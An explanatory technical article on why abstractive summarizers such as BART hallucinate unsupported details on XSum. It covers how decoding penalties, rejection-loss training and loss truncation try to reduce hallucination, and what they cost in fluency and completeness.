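# Penalizing unsupported summaries during beam search, and what it costs in fluency

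## How a summarizer chooses its words, and why the likeliest summary can be unsupported

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source document, while abstractive systems write new ones, which lets them compress and rephrase but also state things that the source does not support. Researchers call such content hallucination. In one family of remedies, the procedure that picks the words subtracts a penalty from the score of any candidate that looks unsupported. The penalty can reduce hallucination, but it can also make the text clumsier, vaguer or less complete.

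Most experiments on such penalties date from before 2025 and used BART, a pretrained neural network from 2020 that researchers fine-tuned on pairs of documents and summaries. Today's large language models summarize far better, but they still build text from next-token probabilities. The mechanics below therefore apply to them too, though BART's error rates do not.

### Probabilities, training and search

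A summarization model takes in a source document $x$ and a prefix, meaning the part of the summary written so far. It then gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of a word) a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole summary $y$ is the product of these:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Multiplying many numbers below one gives a very small result, so programs add their logarithms instead. A summary's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the summary is more likely. An extra token can never raise the sum, so raw log-probability favours short texts.

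The probabilities come from maximum-likelihood training. Developers collect documents with human-written summaries, called references, and adjust the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\log p(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t},x)$$

where $y^*$ is the reference. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the exact token that the human wrote. It counts every reference token alike, whether or not the document supports it, and so, as Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out, it does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful. Suppose a reference contains a sum of money that appears nowhere in the document. The model cannot work the sum out, but giving it almost no probability would incur a huge loss. The cheapest policy over many such cases is to spread probability across plausible sums.

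Once trained, a summarizer searches for a good output, a step called decoding. Scoring every possible summary is impractical because there are too many. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a 10,000-word vocabulary and a ten-word output, which already allow $10^{40}$ sequences. Greedy search picks the most probable token at each step. This needs little compute, but greedy search cannot undo an early bad choice, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) note.

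Beam search is a compromise that keeps $B$ prefixes at a time. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token, scores the results and keeps the $B$ highest-scoring ones. $B$ is the beam size, and people also call each surviving candidate a beam. With $B=1$, this is greedy search. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual version, which runs until $B$ candidates have reached an end marker, rescores them with a correction for length (confusingly known as the "length penalty") and outputs the best.

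A small tree with invented numbers shows the difference. After the prefix "The museum", let the next token be "will" with probability 0.5, "has" with 0.4 and "is" with 0.1. Greedy search takes "will". Beam search with $B=2$ keeps "will" and "has", drops "is", and scores these continuations:

| Continuation | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| will reopen | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.200 | −1.61 |
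| will close | 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 | −1.74 |
| will move | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | −2.08 |
| has reopened | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.360 | −1.02 |
| has closed | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 | −3.22 |

Greedy search ends with "will reopen". Beam search finds "has reopened", which is nearly twice as probable. No continuation starting with "is" could have been more probable than "has reopened".

If the article reports only a plan to reopen next spring, the likelier summary that beam search found is wrong. The search worked correctly, but the model's probabilities were off for this article, and a more thorough search cannot fix that. Older evidence from machine translation also suggests that the most probable text is not quite the right target. Output quality typically drops as beams get wider, and *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) links the success of ordinary beam search to a bias towards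 text that spreads its information evenly.

### Unfaithful is not the same as untrue

A summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world. It can be one without the other. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a BBC article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", which BART summarized with the words "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct but don't appear in the article. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) treats checking consistency as comparing a summary with its source, with no guarantee that the source is true.

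Many papers write "factual" when they mean supported by the source. King and colleagues avoid the term and use "consistent" instead.

Hallucinations also differ in where their content comes from. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material in the document, and extrinsic when it adds material that the document does not contain. Their example is an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", an intrinsic error that mixes up people and offices mentioned in the article. Another called the candidate "Nigel", which is extrinsic and false. A third dated the election to 2016, which is extrinsic but true. Intrinsic errors often contradict the source, but an invented detail can contradict it too, so these labels do not exactly separate contradicted content from content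 that is merely absent.

Estimates of how much added material is true differ a good deal. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. *Hallucinated but Factual!* covers 2,838 names, dates and numbers from 800 BART summaries. About 68% followed from the article, 15.5% were absent from it but true, 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to confirm, and 2% misused something in the article. About half of the extrinsic additions were therefore correct. The two studies used different models. Maynez and colleagues also judged whole summaries, so one false detail could make all of a summary's additions count as erroneous, while the later study judged each entity separately. Either way, a penalty on everything unsupported will remove some true background along with the errors.

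### XSum and its missing first sentences

Nearly all of these numbers come from one dataset. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article opens with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. They used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. The documents average 431 words and the summaries 23. They wanted a task that copying could not solve, and they succeeded, since about 36% of the words and 83% of the two-word sequences in the summaries do not occur in the document.

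A journalist writes an opening sentence for people who will read on, so a full name, an age or a sum of money may appear only there. If that sentence is removed from the article and used as the target summary, the model must learn to produce details that are missing from its input.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check each of 500 references. In 76.9% of them, all three marked at least one word in common as hallucinated. Extrinsic content appeared in 73.1% of the references and intrinsic content in 7.4%. King and colleagues counted by word and judged 17.8% of the words in XSum references unsupported, against 1.6% for CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset whose summaries stay close to the article's wording. The gap is large, though the percentages are rough because they examined only twenty examples from each dataset.

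Models trained on XSum learn to add content that isn't in the article, as the reference summaries do. The four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested put such extrinsic content into 63% to 72% of their summaries, a little below the rate in the references. Their intrinsic rate was 17% to 20%, more than double that of the references, so noisy training data cannot fully explain the errors. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) manually checked 100 BART summaries of XSum articles and classed 60% of the errors as extrinsic and 40% as intrinsic. They attributed the intrinsic errors largely to models wrongly combining distant parts of an article.

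### Six beams, six grants

*Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses an XSum article about a new cancer research centre in Manchester to show what this does to a beam. The article mentions 150 additional researchers, the types of cancer they will study and the partners behind the centre. It also quotes a hospital executive on what the funding would make possible, but it doesn't give the amount. The reference summary is the journalist's opening sentence, which includes the amount, £12.8m from the government.

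BART, with a beam size of six, returned six candidates. All begin "The University of Manchester has been awarded" and end with the same words about helping to fund the centre. They differ only in the size of the grant: £3.5m, £1.3m, £1.2m, £1.5m, £5m and £4.5m. The source supports none of these amounts, and none matches the reference.

None of the six candidates was faithful, so choosing among them more carefully would not have helped. The problem started earlier, with "has been awarded", a phrase that in XSum is often followed by a sum of money. Cao and colleagues describe this as noise that can "break" beam search, because wording associated with unsupported details is itself highly probable, so it fills the beam and pushes out summaries that don't mention money.

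### Why a guess can beat saying nothing

King and colleagues offer an argument for why a likelihood-maximizing model does this. They consider a "field", a piece of information that summaries on some topic usually include. For football transfers, fields include the player's first name, his position and the length of the deal. Let $F$ be the value of a field in the summary, and let $\varnothing$ mean that the summary leaves the field out. The model's probabilities over whole summaries imply a probability $P(F=f\mid x)$ for each value, including $\varnothing$. The most probable summary then contains the value

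$$f^*=\arg\max_f P(F=f\mid x)$$

So the summarizer includes a detail whenever its best single guess is more probable than leaving the detail out. This can happen even when the guess is probably wrong, because omissions are rare in the training data.

Their example is an article about Cheltenham Town signing the striker Brian Graham from Hibernian on a free transfer. Without its opening sentence, the article mentions a two-year contract but not Graham's first name or position. BART's summary called him "midfielder Scott Graham" and said he was joining "on loan until the end of the season". The wrong first name and position fill gaps in the article, while the loan contradicts it.

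In a sample of 43 summaries of player signings, King and colleagues found that all gave the full name, 88% gave the position and 78% gave the length of the deal. If an article offers no clue to the player's position, a model that has learned these frequencies gives omission a probability of about 0.12 and divides the other 0.88 among the positions. With four positions (goalkeeper, defender, midfielder, striker), the likeliest has a probability of at least 0.22, so it always beats omission. If the likeliest is "midfielder", at 0.35, the summary will call the player a midfielder even though the model gives the other three positions a combined probability of 0.53. The problem is worse for first names, because omission has a probability close to zero and even an unlikely name can beat it.

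The argument rests on a simplifying assumption, which King and colleagues state openly, that if one field value is more probable than another, the best summary containing the first is also more probable than the best summary containing the second. This seems safe when the two summaries differ by one swapped word. It is less safe when one summary omits the detail, because the probability of omission may be split among many wordings. A summary that guesses the detail can then be more probable than any single summary that omits it, even though omission is more probable overall.

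They also hold only if the decoder finds the true maximum, which beam search may not do. This could matter for the Manchester grant, because a sum of money has many more possible values than a football position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a summary mentions a grant with probability 0.9, spread evenly over ten amounts, and mentions none with probability 0.1. Each amount then has probability 0.09, so an exact search would leave the grant out. Greedy search would include it, because it takes the 0.9 branch before it reaches the amounts. A wider beam might keep the branch without the grant, unless different wordings of the grant fill the beam.

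Some direct evidence supports the guessing account. In BART's summaries of signings, the common positions were even more common than in the training summaries, as expected if the model falls back on frequent values when the article doesn't settle the question. King and colleagues also wrote a three-sentence article about a fatal fire and made nine versions by varying the type of building and an invented location. All nine summaries hallucinated the location, and eight mentioned arrests or people in hospital, which the article did not. Nine outputs from one template is a small test, and King and colleagues expect hallucination to be more complicated than this one mechanism. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) survey the causes of hallucination in large language models and attribute them to data, training and inference, all of which the guessing account involves.

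### The measures

Experiments on decoding penalties report their results in a handful of measures:

- *ROUGE* (2004) counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with human-written references. ROUGE-1 counts single words.
- FactCC, from Kryściński and colleagues, is a classifier that labels a summary sentence consistent or inconsistent with the source. Its training examples are article sentences that a program altered, for instance by swapping names or numbers.
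- DAE, or dependency arc entailment, comes from *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020). It checks each grammatical link between two words of the summary against the source, and one unsupported link fails the whole summary.
- EntFA, from *Hallucinated but Factual!*, classifies each named entity as hallucinated or not and as factual or not. It compares the entity's probability with and without the source and checks whether the entity appears there.
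- *MiniCheck* (2024) is a small model, with 770 million parameters in its best version, that labels each sentence supported or unsupported by a document.
- MAUVE, from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, scores how closely a collection of machine text resembles a collection of human text, up to a maximum of 1. Its designers meant it for open-ended writing such as stories, not for summaries.
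- Human ratings take several forms. King and colleagues had annotators score consistency and fluency separately from 1 to 5, while Cao and colleagues asked people which of two summaries was more faithful.

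## What a penalty does to the beam-search score

A decoding penalty adds a second term to the log-probability, so that the search looks for

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\;\bigl[\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\,R(y)\bigr]$$

Here $R(y)$ is a number that should be high when the summary looks unsupported, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much log-probability each unit of $R$ subtracts from the score. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary decoding. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira, in *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, call the general scheme regularized decoding. If $\lambda=2$ and one candidate's $R$ is 0.5 higher than another's, its penalty is larger by one unit of log-probability, so it has to be about 2.7 times as probable as the other to get the same score.

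### Where the penalty acts

A decoder can subtract the penalty from each prefix's score at every step, before it picks the $B$ prefixes to keep. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) does this with a measure of the model's uncertainty. The decoder then drops high-uncertainty prefixes early and keeps others in their place.

Alternatively, the decoder can run the search as usual and use $R$ only to re-sort the finished candidates. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reranks the ten summaries that a beam of ten returns. This takes fairly little compute because only ten texts need scoring. The texts are also complete, as most faithfulness classifiers require.

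A ban is the extreme case, with $R$ set to infinity for certain continuations, so no log-probability can make up for it. King and colleagues keep a set of forbidden paths inside an otherwise normal beam search. Because bans can leave the search with no allowed continuation, their decoder can also backtrack. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) combines bans with finite penalties. It bans every token outside a set of the most likely ones, and within that set it subtracts a finite penalty from the scores of tokens that an entailment model rates as unsupported.

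### Length and coverage

Machine translation used such corrections well before anyone aimed them at hallucination. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) scores a translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ by

$$s(y,x)=\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{lp}(y)}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\log\min\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}a_{ij},\,1\Bigr),\qquad \mathrm{lp}(y)=\frac{(5+|y|)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}}$$

Dividing by $\mathrm{lp}(y)$ offsets the advantage that raw log-probability gives to short outputs. The other term penalizes poor coverage of the source. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ measures how strongly the model draws on source word $i$ while producing output word $j$. If the weights on a source word add up to 1 or more, there is no penalty for that word. If they add up to only 0.1, the translation has probably skipped the word, and its score drops by $2.3\beta$.

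The coverage term is a penalty of the form above. Length normalization doesn't quite fit that form, because it divides the score instead of subtracting from it. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a simpler alternative that does fit, in which each word adds a fixed reward to the score.

On an English-to-French development set, these corrections raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.4 at $\alpha=\beta=0.2$. At $\alpha=\beta=1$, BLEU fell to 27.2, below the uncorrected score. Either correction alone gave about the same gain as the two together at 0.2, reaching 31.4 with coverage and 31.2 with length normalization. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) also reports no further gain from coverage once the length penalty was large enough.

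A second experiment in the Google paper is more relevant to hallucination penalties. After the developers trained the same kind of model further, using reinforcement learning that rewarded good translations, the best setting improved BLEU only from 32.0 to 32.2. They attribute the small gain to the model having already learned to cover the whole source. A penalty helps less when training has already fixed the problem it targets.

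### Beam search as a penalty in disguise

A model's most probable output can be useless. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable translations under translation models, and more than half the time the result was the empty string. Beam search seems to do well partly because it fails to find these outputs.

*If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* turns this into a statement about penalties. The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability, $u_t(y_t)=-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$. Now penalize each step by how far its surprisal exceeds that of the likeliest available token:

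$$R_{\text{greedy}}(y)=\sum_{t}\Bigl(u_t(y_t)-\min_{v}u_t(v)\Bigr)^2$$

In the museum example, "will reopen" uses the most likely token at both steps, so its penalty is zero. "Has reopened" begins with a token of probability 0.4 when one of 0.5 was available, which adds a penalty of $(\ln 0.5-\ln 0.4)^2\approx0.05$. Its total log-probability is 0.59 higher than that of "will reopen", so it scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches about 12. Beyond that, even an exact search returns "will reopen", the greedy answer. The paper proves that as $\lambda$ grows without limit, exact search under this penalty always gives the same output as greedy search. A version of the penalty defined on sets of $B$ candidates gives beam search.

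Meister, Cotterell and Vieira connect this to a hypothesis from psycholinguistics that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. The penalty discourages choosing a very surprising token now to get predictable ones later. The empty string is the extreme case, because it ends the sentence with one very surprising token and needs no others. In their English-to-French tests, plain beam search scored 36.4 BLEU with a beam of 5, 32.8 with 100 and 14.7 with 500. With penalties of this family, or with length normalization, the score stayed above 35 even with a beam of 500.

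That is good evidence that beam search has a useful bias, but weaker evidence that evenness is the reason. The most direct measures of evenness, such as the variance of the surprisals, did worst among the penalties tested. The better ones also penalize high surprisal itself. None of them measures whether the source supports the text. A hallucination penalty is added to a search that already has its own bias, and that bias weakens as the beam widens.

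### Penalties on the prefix and penalties on the next token

Suppose the beam holds a prefix $h$ with score $S(h)$. Extending it by a token $v$ gives

$$S(hv)=S(h)+\log p(v\mid h,x)-\lambda\,r(h,v)$$

where $r(h,v)$ is the penalty for this step. A great deal turns on whether $r$ really depends on $v$.

For entropy it doesn't. The entropy after a prefix is

$$H(h)=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid h,x)\log p(v\mid h,x)$$

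which describes the whole distribution, so every possible next token gets the same value. The same goes for the rejection probability. These are prefix-level penalties. Xiao and Wang name this as a limitation of their own method, since the uncertainty belongs to the context and not to the predicted token.

A token-level penalty differs between next tokens. With pointwise mutual information (PMI), for example, $r(h,v)$ is the token's log-probability without the source, so tokens that would be likely whatever the article said fall in score relative to the others. Another example is a check on whether the source entails the prefix with $v$ attached. In the version by Harary and colleagues, a token whose extended prefix has an entailment probability of 0.1 loses $2.2\lambda$, and one at 0.5 or above loses nothing. Some methods combine the two levels. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations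 in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) applies the PMI penalty only when entropy passes a threshold.

With a single beam, a prefix-level penalty has no effect at all. Both $S(h)$ and $\lambda r(h)$ are the same for every $v$, so

$$\arg\max_{v}\bigl[S(h)+\log p(v\mid h,x)-\lambda r(h)\bigr]=\arg\max_{v}\log p(v\mid h,x)$$

Greedy search writes the same summary however large $\lambda$ is. The penalty doesn't change sampling one token at a time either, because subtracting a constant from every log-probability multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one. This matters for newer systems because, as *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) notes, recent large language models often sample. The derivation also fits Cao and colleagues'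 finding that, at a beam size of one, their rejection penalty left the error rate almost the same as plain BART's.

With several beams, the constant differs from prefix to prefix. Token $w$ after prefix $h_2$ overtakes token $v$ after prefix $h_1$ when

$$\lambda\,[r(h_1)-r(h_2)]>\bigl[S(h_1)+\log p(v\mid h_1,x)\bigr]-\bigl[S(h_2)+\log p(w\mid h_2,x)\bigr]$$

So the penalty can move the search to another prefix, provided that the beam still holds one.

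This example uses two beams and invented numbers. An article mentions a university's grant but not the amount. Prefix A is "The university has been awarded", with a score of −1.0, and prefix B is "The university has announced", with −2.2. The model's prediction of the next word is uncertain after A, so a prefix-level penalty is 1.2 after A and 0.1 after B. A token-level penalty is 2.5 for either sum of money and 0.1 for any other word. The weight is $\lambda=1$, and bold marks the two continuations that survive.

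| Continuation (probability of the token) | No penalty | Prefix-level | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + "£3.5m" (0.30) | **−2.20** | **−3.40** | −4.70 |
| A + "£1.3m" (0.25) | **−2.39** | −3.59 | −4.89 |
| A + "funding" (0.05) | −4.00 | −5.20 | −4.10 |
| B + "plans" (0.60) | −2.71 | **−2.81** | **−2.81** |
| B + "details" (0.20) | −3.81 | −3.91 | **−3.91** |

Without a penalty, invented sums fill both places in the beam and prefix B drops out. The prefix-level penalty puts "has announced plans" first but leaves an invented sum in second place. "Plans" enters the beam when the penalty weight is above roughly 0.3, and continuations of B fill both places when it is above roughly 1.5.

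"Awarded funding" would be a good continuation of A, but a prefix-level penalty can never rank it above "£3.5m", because it stays 1.79 behind at every weight. The token-level penalty reverses that order, so even a greedy decoder that held only prefix A would write "awarded funding".

The prefix-level penalty also lowers the scores of correct and incorrect continuations equally. If the article did give the sum, but in a form that left the model uncertain, the correct figure would lose as much as the invented ones. The advantage of the penalty is that it takes little computation. It needs only one number per prefix, and the entropy can be computed from the model's existing output, whereas an entailment check has to score each candidate token separately.

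### Sums, averages and length

$R(y)$ combines a summary's per-token penalties into one value, such as their sum, average or maximum. In a hypothetical 20-token summary where one token has a penalty of 3.0 and the other nineteen have 0.05 each, the sum is 3.95, the average is about 0.20 and the maximum is 3.0. Adding ten more tokens with penalties of 0.05 raises the sum to 4.45, lowers the average to about 0.15 and leaves the maximum unchanged.

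A summed penalty lowers the score even for harmless words, which adds to the existing bias of log-probability toward short outputs. Xiao and Wang warn that limiting total uncertainty can shorten the text. In their image-captioning tests, the heaviest weight on one of their uncertainty measures shortened the average caption only slightly, from 9.31 words to 9.12. The number of objects mentioned fell by 11%, so counting words would have missed most of the loss.

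Averaging the penalty over tokens keeps it from growing with length, but padding the summary with low-penalty tokens then lowers it. Taking the maximum avoids both problems, though a second invented detail adds nothing to the penalty unless it is worse than the first. Cao and colleagues define both versions and use the averaged one for their main results. They call it the "sum regularizer", but their formula divides by the number of tokens.

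During the search, averaging the penalty is the same as summing it with a weight of $\lambda/t$, because all unfinished prefixes have the same length at step $t$. If $\lambda=5$, the effective weight is 1.0 at the fifth token and 0.25 at the twentieth. An averaged penalty applied at each step is therefore heaviest early on, when a prefix contains little that could be unsupported. Summing and averaging differ by more than this weight only when the decoder compares finished candidates of different lengths. Weights from different papers can't be compared directly, because for a 20-token summary, a weight of 5 on an average is the same as 0.25 on a sum.

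Length normalization can also change the penalty's relative weight. If a decoder divides a finished summary's log-probability by its length but leaves the summed penalty undivided, the penalty on a 20-token summary counts twenty times as much relative to log-probability as it would without normalization.

### What the beam has already thrown away

A penalty on finished candidates is applied after the search has discarded nearly all the alternatives. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a continuation has to stay competitive at every depth to reach the end. A candidate dropped at the second token is lost even if its final score would have been good.

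*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives an example in which pruning helps. The sentence is about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, and by the third step its correct translation scores worse than the empty one. But the empty translation starts in 622nd place, so any beam of normal size drops it immediately. Pruning can also remove a cautious summary. If a version that leaves out the grant starts in twentieth place and the beam holds six, no penalty applied to the finished list can bring it back.

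The stopping rule can also remove candidates. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), widely used software stops once the number of finished candidates equals the beam size, then returns the best of them and discards the unfinished ones. A faithful summary that needs a few more words may never receive a final score.

Wan and colleagues measured the highest faithfulness score among all the summaries that beam search returned at various beam sizes. That score rose clearly with beam size, while the score of the summary that the search ranked first barely improved. This suggests that wider beams contain better candidates but log-probability does a poor job of picking them out. Part of the rise is inevitable, though, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few.

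Reranking can't help when every candidate has the error, as with the six Manchester grants. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) shows five candidates for an article about a car accident involving the tennis player Venus Williams, in which a 78-year-old man died. All five wrongly report that Williams died. When Sridhar and Visser gave an entailment score some weight during the search, all five candidates instead identified the victim as a man. They chose this single example to illustrate the method.

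Applying the penalty at every step doesn't remove the limit entirely, because the decoder still chooses only among extensions of the $B$ prefixes it holds. The phrase "has been awarded" is harmless in itself, so a prefix-level penalty may stay low until the decoder reaches the amount. By then every prefix in the beam may be about an award, in which case the penalty lowers all their scores about equally and hardly changes the ranking. A wider beam keeps more alternatives but risks weakening the bias that makes beam search work. Wan and colleagues try to apply the penalty earlier by letting the model finish the summary for each candidate token and then scoring the result. The decoder can then take the invented amount into account before it commits to the award, but it has to write a whole summary for every token it considers.

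## Training a model to give a probability of rejection

An ordinary summarizer has no output to signal that a detail is missing from the source. Cao and colleagues therefore add a class to the vocabulary that means, in effect, that the token cannot be predicted from the source. The probability the model assigns to this class is the rejection probability.

The model trains on the same articles and reference summaries as before, and only the loss changes. It learns when to reject without anyone having to mark the unsupported details in the summaries.

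### The rejection loss

Let $\rho_t$ be the rejection probability at position $t$. Let $q_t$ be the probability of the reference token after rescaling the ordinary tokens' probabilities to sum to one. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\Bigl[(1-\rho_t)\,(-\log q_t)+\alpha\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_t}\Bigr],\qquad q_t=\frac{p(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t},x)}{1-\rho_t}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss multiplied by $1-\rho_t$, so the model can reduce it by rejecting. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes rejection. It is zero when $\rho_t=0$ and grows without limit as $\rho_t$ approaches one.

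Rejection lowers the total loss only where the ordinary loss is high. Suppose the model assigns $q=0.02$ to a sum of money in the reference, so the ordinary loss is 3.91. With $\alpha=1$, a rejection probability of 0.5 lowers the total to 2.65, and 0.75 lowers it to 2.36, but 0.95 brings it back up to 3.19. For a token to which the model assigns $q=0.9$, the ordinary loss is only 0.11, and a rejection probability of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.75.

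The model can learn that the figure after "has been awarded £" is hard to predict when the article doesn't contain one. It can't learn to reject "£12.8m" itself, because it computes $\rho_t$ from the article and the prefix, without seeing the reference token.

For the first part of training, Cao and colleagues fix $\rho_t$ at zero, which restores the ordinary loss and lets the model learn easy patterns quickly. After this warm-up, they apply the rejection loss only to tokens in entities such as names, dates and numbers. In the notes to their code, they explain that uncertainty about entities mainly reflects doubt about the facts, while uncertainty about most other words also reflects the many ways to phrase a summary. They train BART on XSum this way for 20,000 steps, with $\alpha=1$.

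If greedy search is allowed to output the extra class, the trained model still begins its summary of the Manchester article with "The University of Manchester has been awarded £", but then puts a rejection marker where the figure would go. That isn't a usable summary, so in normal decoding Cao and colleagues bar the marker from the output and use only its probability.

### Abstention in image classification

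The loss comes from work on mislabelled photographs. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) gave an image classifier an extra class for abstaining and trained it with the same two terms. In one experiment, they smudged 10% of the training images and randomized the labels of those images. The classifier learned to abstain on almost exactly the smudged images. In another, they randomized the labels of all the monkey images, and the classifier abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set.

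An ordinary classifier trained on the same monkey data assigned many of the monkeys to a wrong class with a confidence above 0.9. A confidence threshold would have missed those errors, which is a reason to learn abstention during training. In XSum, a phrase like "has been awarded £" can be a visible sign, like the smudge, that the next label is unreliable.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also argue that if $\alpha$ stays fixed, the abstention rate goes to either one or zero with enough training. If $\alpha$ is tiny, the classifier abstains on everything and stops learning. Otherwise it eventually memorizes even the random labels and stops abstaining. In the smudge experiment, abstention fell steeply each time the learning rate dropped, and accuracy on new images got worse.

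They address this by training without abstention for 20 passes through the data, then starting $\alpha$ low and raising it gradually. This prevents the first failure but only delays the second, so they suggest using the error on held-out images to decide when to stop. Cao and colleagues keep $\alpha$ fixed, but the training command in their code allows at most three passes through XSum, which probably leaves little time for memorization.

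### The ideal rejection probability

The loss implies an ideal value of $\rho$, and a little calculus gives it. Let $\ell$ be the expected ordinary loss at some position, meaning the average of $-\log q$ over the tokens that references might have there. The best $\rho$ minimizes

$$f(\rho)=(1-\rho)\,\ell-\alpha\log(1-\rho),\qquad f'(\rho)=-\ell+\frac{\alpha}{1-\rho}$$

If $\ell\le\alpha$, the derivative is never negative, so the minimum is at $\rho=0$. If $\ell>\alpha$, the derivative is zero at $1-\rho=\alpha/\ell$. Together,

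$$\rho^*=\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{\alpha}{\ell}\Bigr)$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\ell=4$, the ideal rejection probability is 0.75. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 lowers it to 0.5. The formula also fits both failures of the image classifier. As a network memorizes its training labels, $\ell$ falls below $\alpha$ and $\rho^*$ becomes zero. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, $\rho^*$ is close to one almost everywhere.

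A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the tokens occur. For such a model, the expected loss equals the entropy of its next-token distribution, so $\rho^*$ stays at zero until the entropy exceeds $\alpha$ and then rises towards one. The rejection probability is therefore a learned measure of uncertainty, closely related to the entropy that other penalties use directly.

Unfortunately, this makes a guessed weekday less likely to be rejected than a guessed first name, even when the article supports neither. If a summary needs a weekday that the article doesn't give, and all seven are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 7\approx1.95$. The ideal rejection probability is then 0.49 with $\alpha=1$ and zero with $\alpha=2$. For a first name spread evenly over 200 possibilities, the values are 0.81 and 0.62.

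Real models aren't perfectly calibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the training that makes a language model follow requests, pushes both correct and incorrect predictions to near-zero entropy. On questions that two such models answered with at least 95% confidence, declining to answer the most uncertain fifth raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. For an overconfident model, $\ell$ is well above the entropy. A rejection class trained on real references should follow $\ell$, so in principle it could still indicate uncertainty when the entropy is near zero. The paper's experiment doesn't settle this, because it tests signals computed after training.

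When the model is trained on entities alone, the relevant $\ell$ is the expected loss on entity tokens only. After "The university has announced", a reference might continue with "plans", "details" or "that", so the entropy is high. But none of these words is an entity, so the model doesn't learn to reject from them.

At many positions, the summary could continue with either an entity or an ordinary word. The optimal $\rho$ there depends on whether the ordinary loss counts the extra class among the possible outputs. If it does, every ordinary reference word pushes $\rho$ down. With $\alpha=1$, $\ell=4$ and an entity in half of the references, the optimum drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

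Because the rejection loss is restricted to entities, it also gives the model no training on other kinds of error. For example, BART's summary of the Brian Graham signing wrongly called him a "midfielder" who was joining "on loan", and neither phrase is a name, date or number.

### Dropping the noisy data instead

Loss truncation is based on the same observation, that noisy references tend to have high loss, but it removes them from training. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news texts and their headlines. About 35% contained facts missing from the text, and these headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

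The method first trains a model normally, since early losses are little help in identifying noisy examples. It then keeps a running estimate of the loss distribution and ignores every example whose loss is above a chosen percentile. Kang and Hashimoto set it to drop 60% of the Gigaword examples. They also sampled several headlines at a time and chose among the most probable. Crowd workers gave the results an average accuracy score of 3.79, compared with 3.51 for beam search from the ordinary model and 3.63 for the human headlines, which often contained facts missing from the article. The gain over beam search comes from both dropping high-loss examples and selecting among sampled headlines.

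On XSum, dropping whole summaries works less well. Goyal, Xu and colleagues found in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) that it did not make BART's summaries better supported by the article. They suspect that three or four wrong words in a summary of twenty have too little effect on its average loss. They had more success dropping individual tokens. After 5,000 ordinary steps, they trained for another 5,000 while ignoring the half of the tokens with the highest loss. The error rate fell, and the summaries were no less abstractive.

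One of their examples is a reference about "Bristol flanker Jack Lam", whose first name and position are missing from the article. The method dropped "Jack" and "flank" but kept "er", because "er" is easy to predict once "flank" is there. The rejection probability should likewise be high at the first piece of an invented name and low after it.

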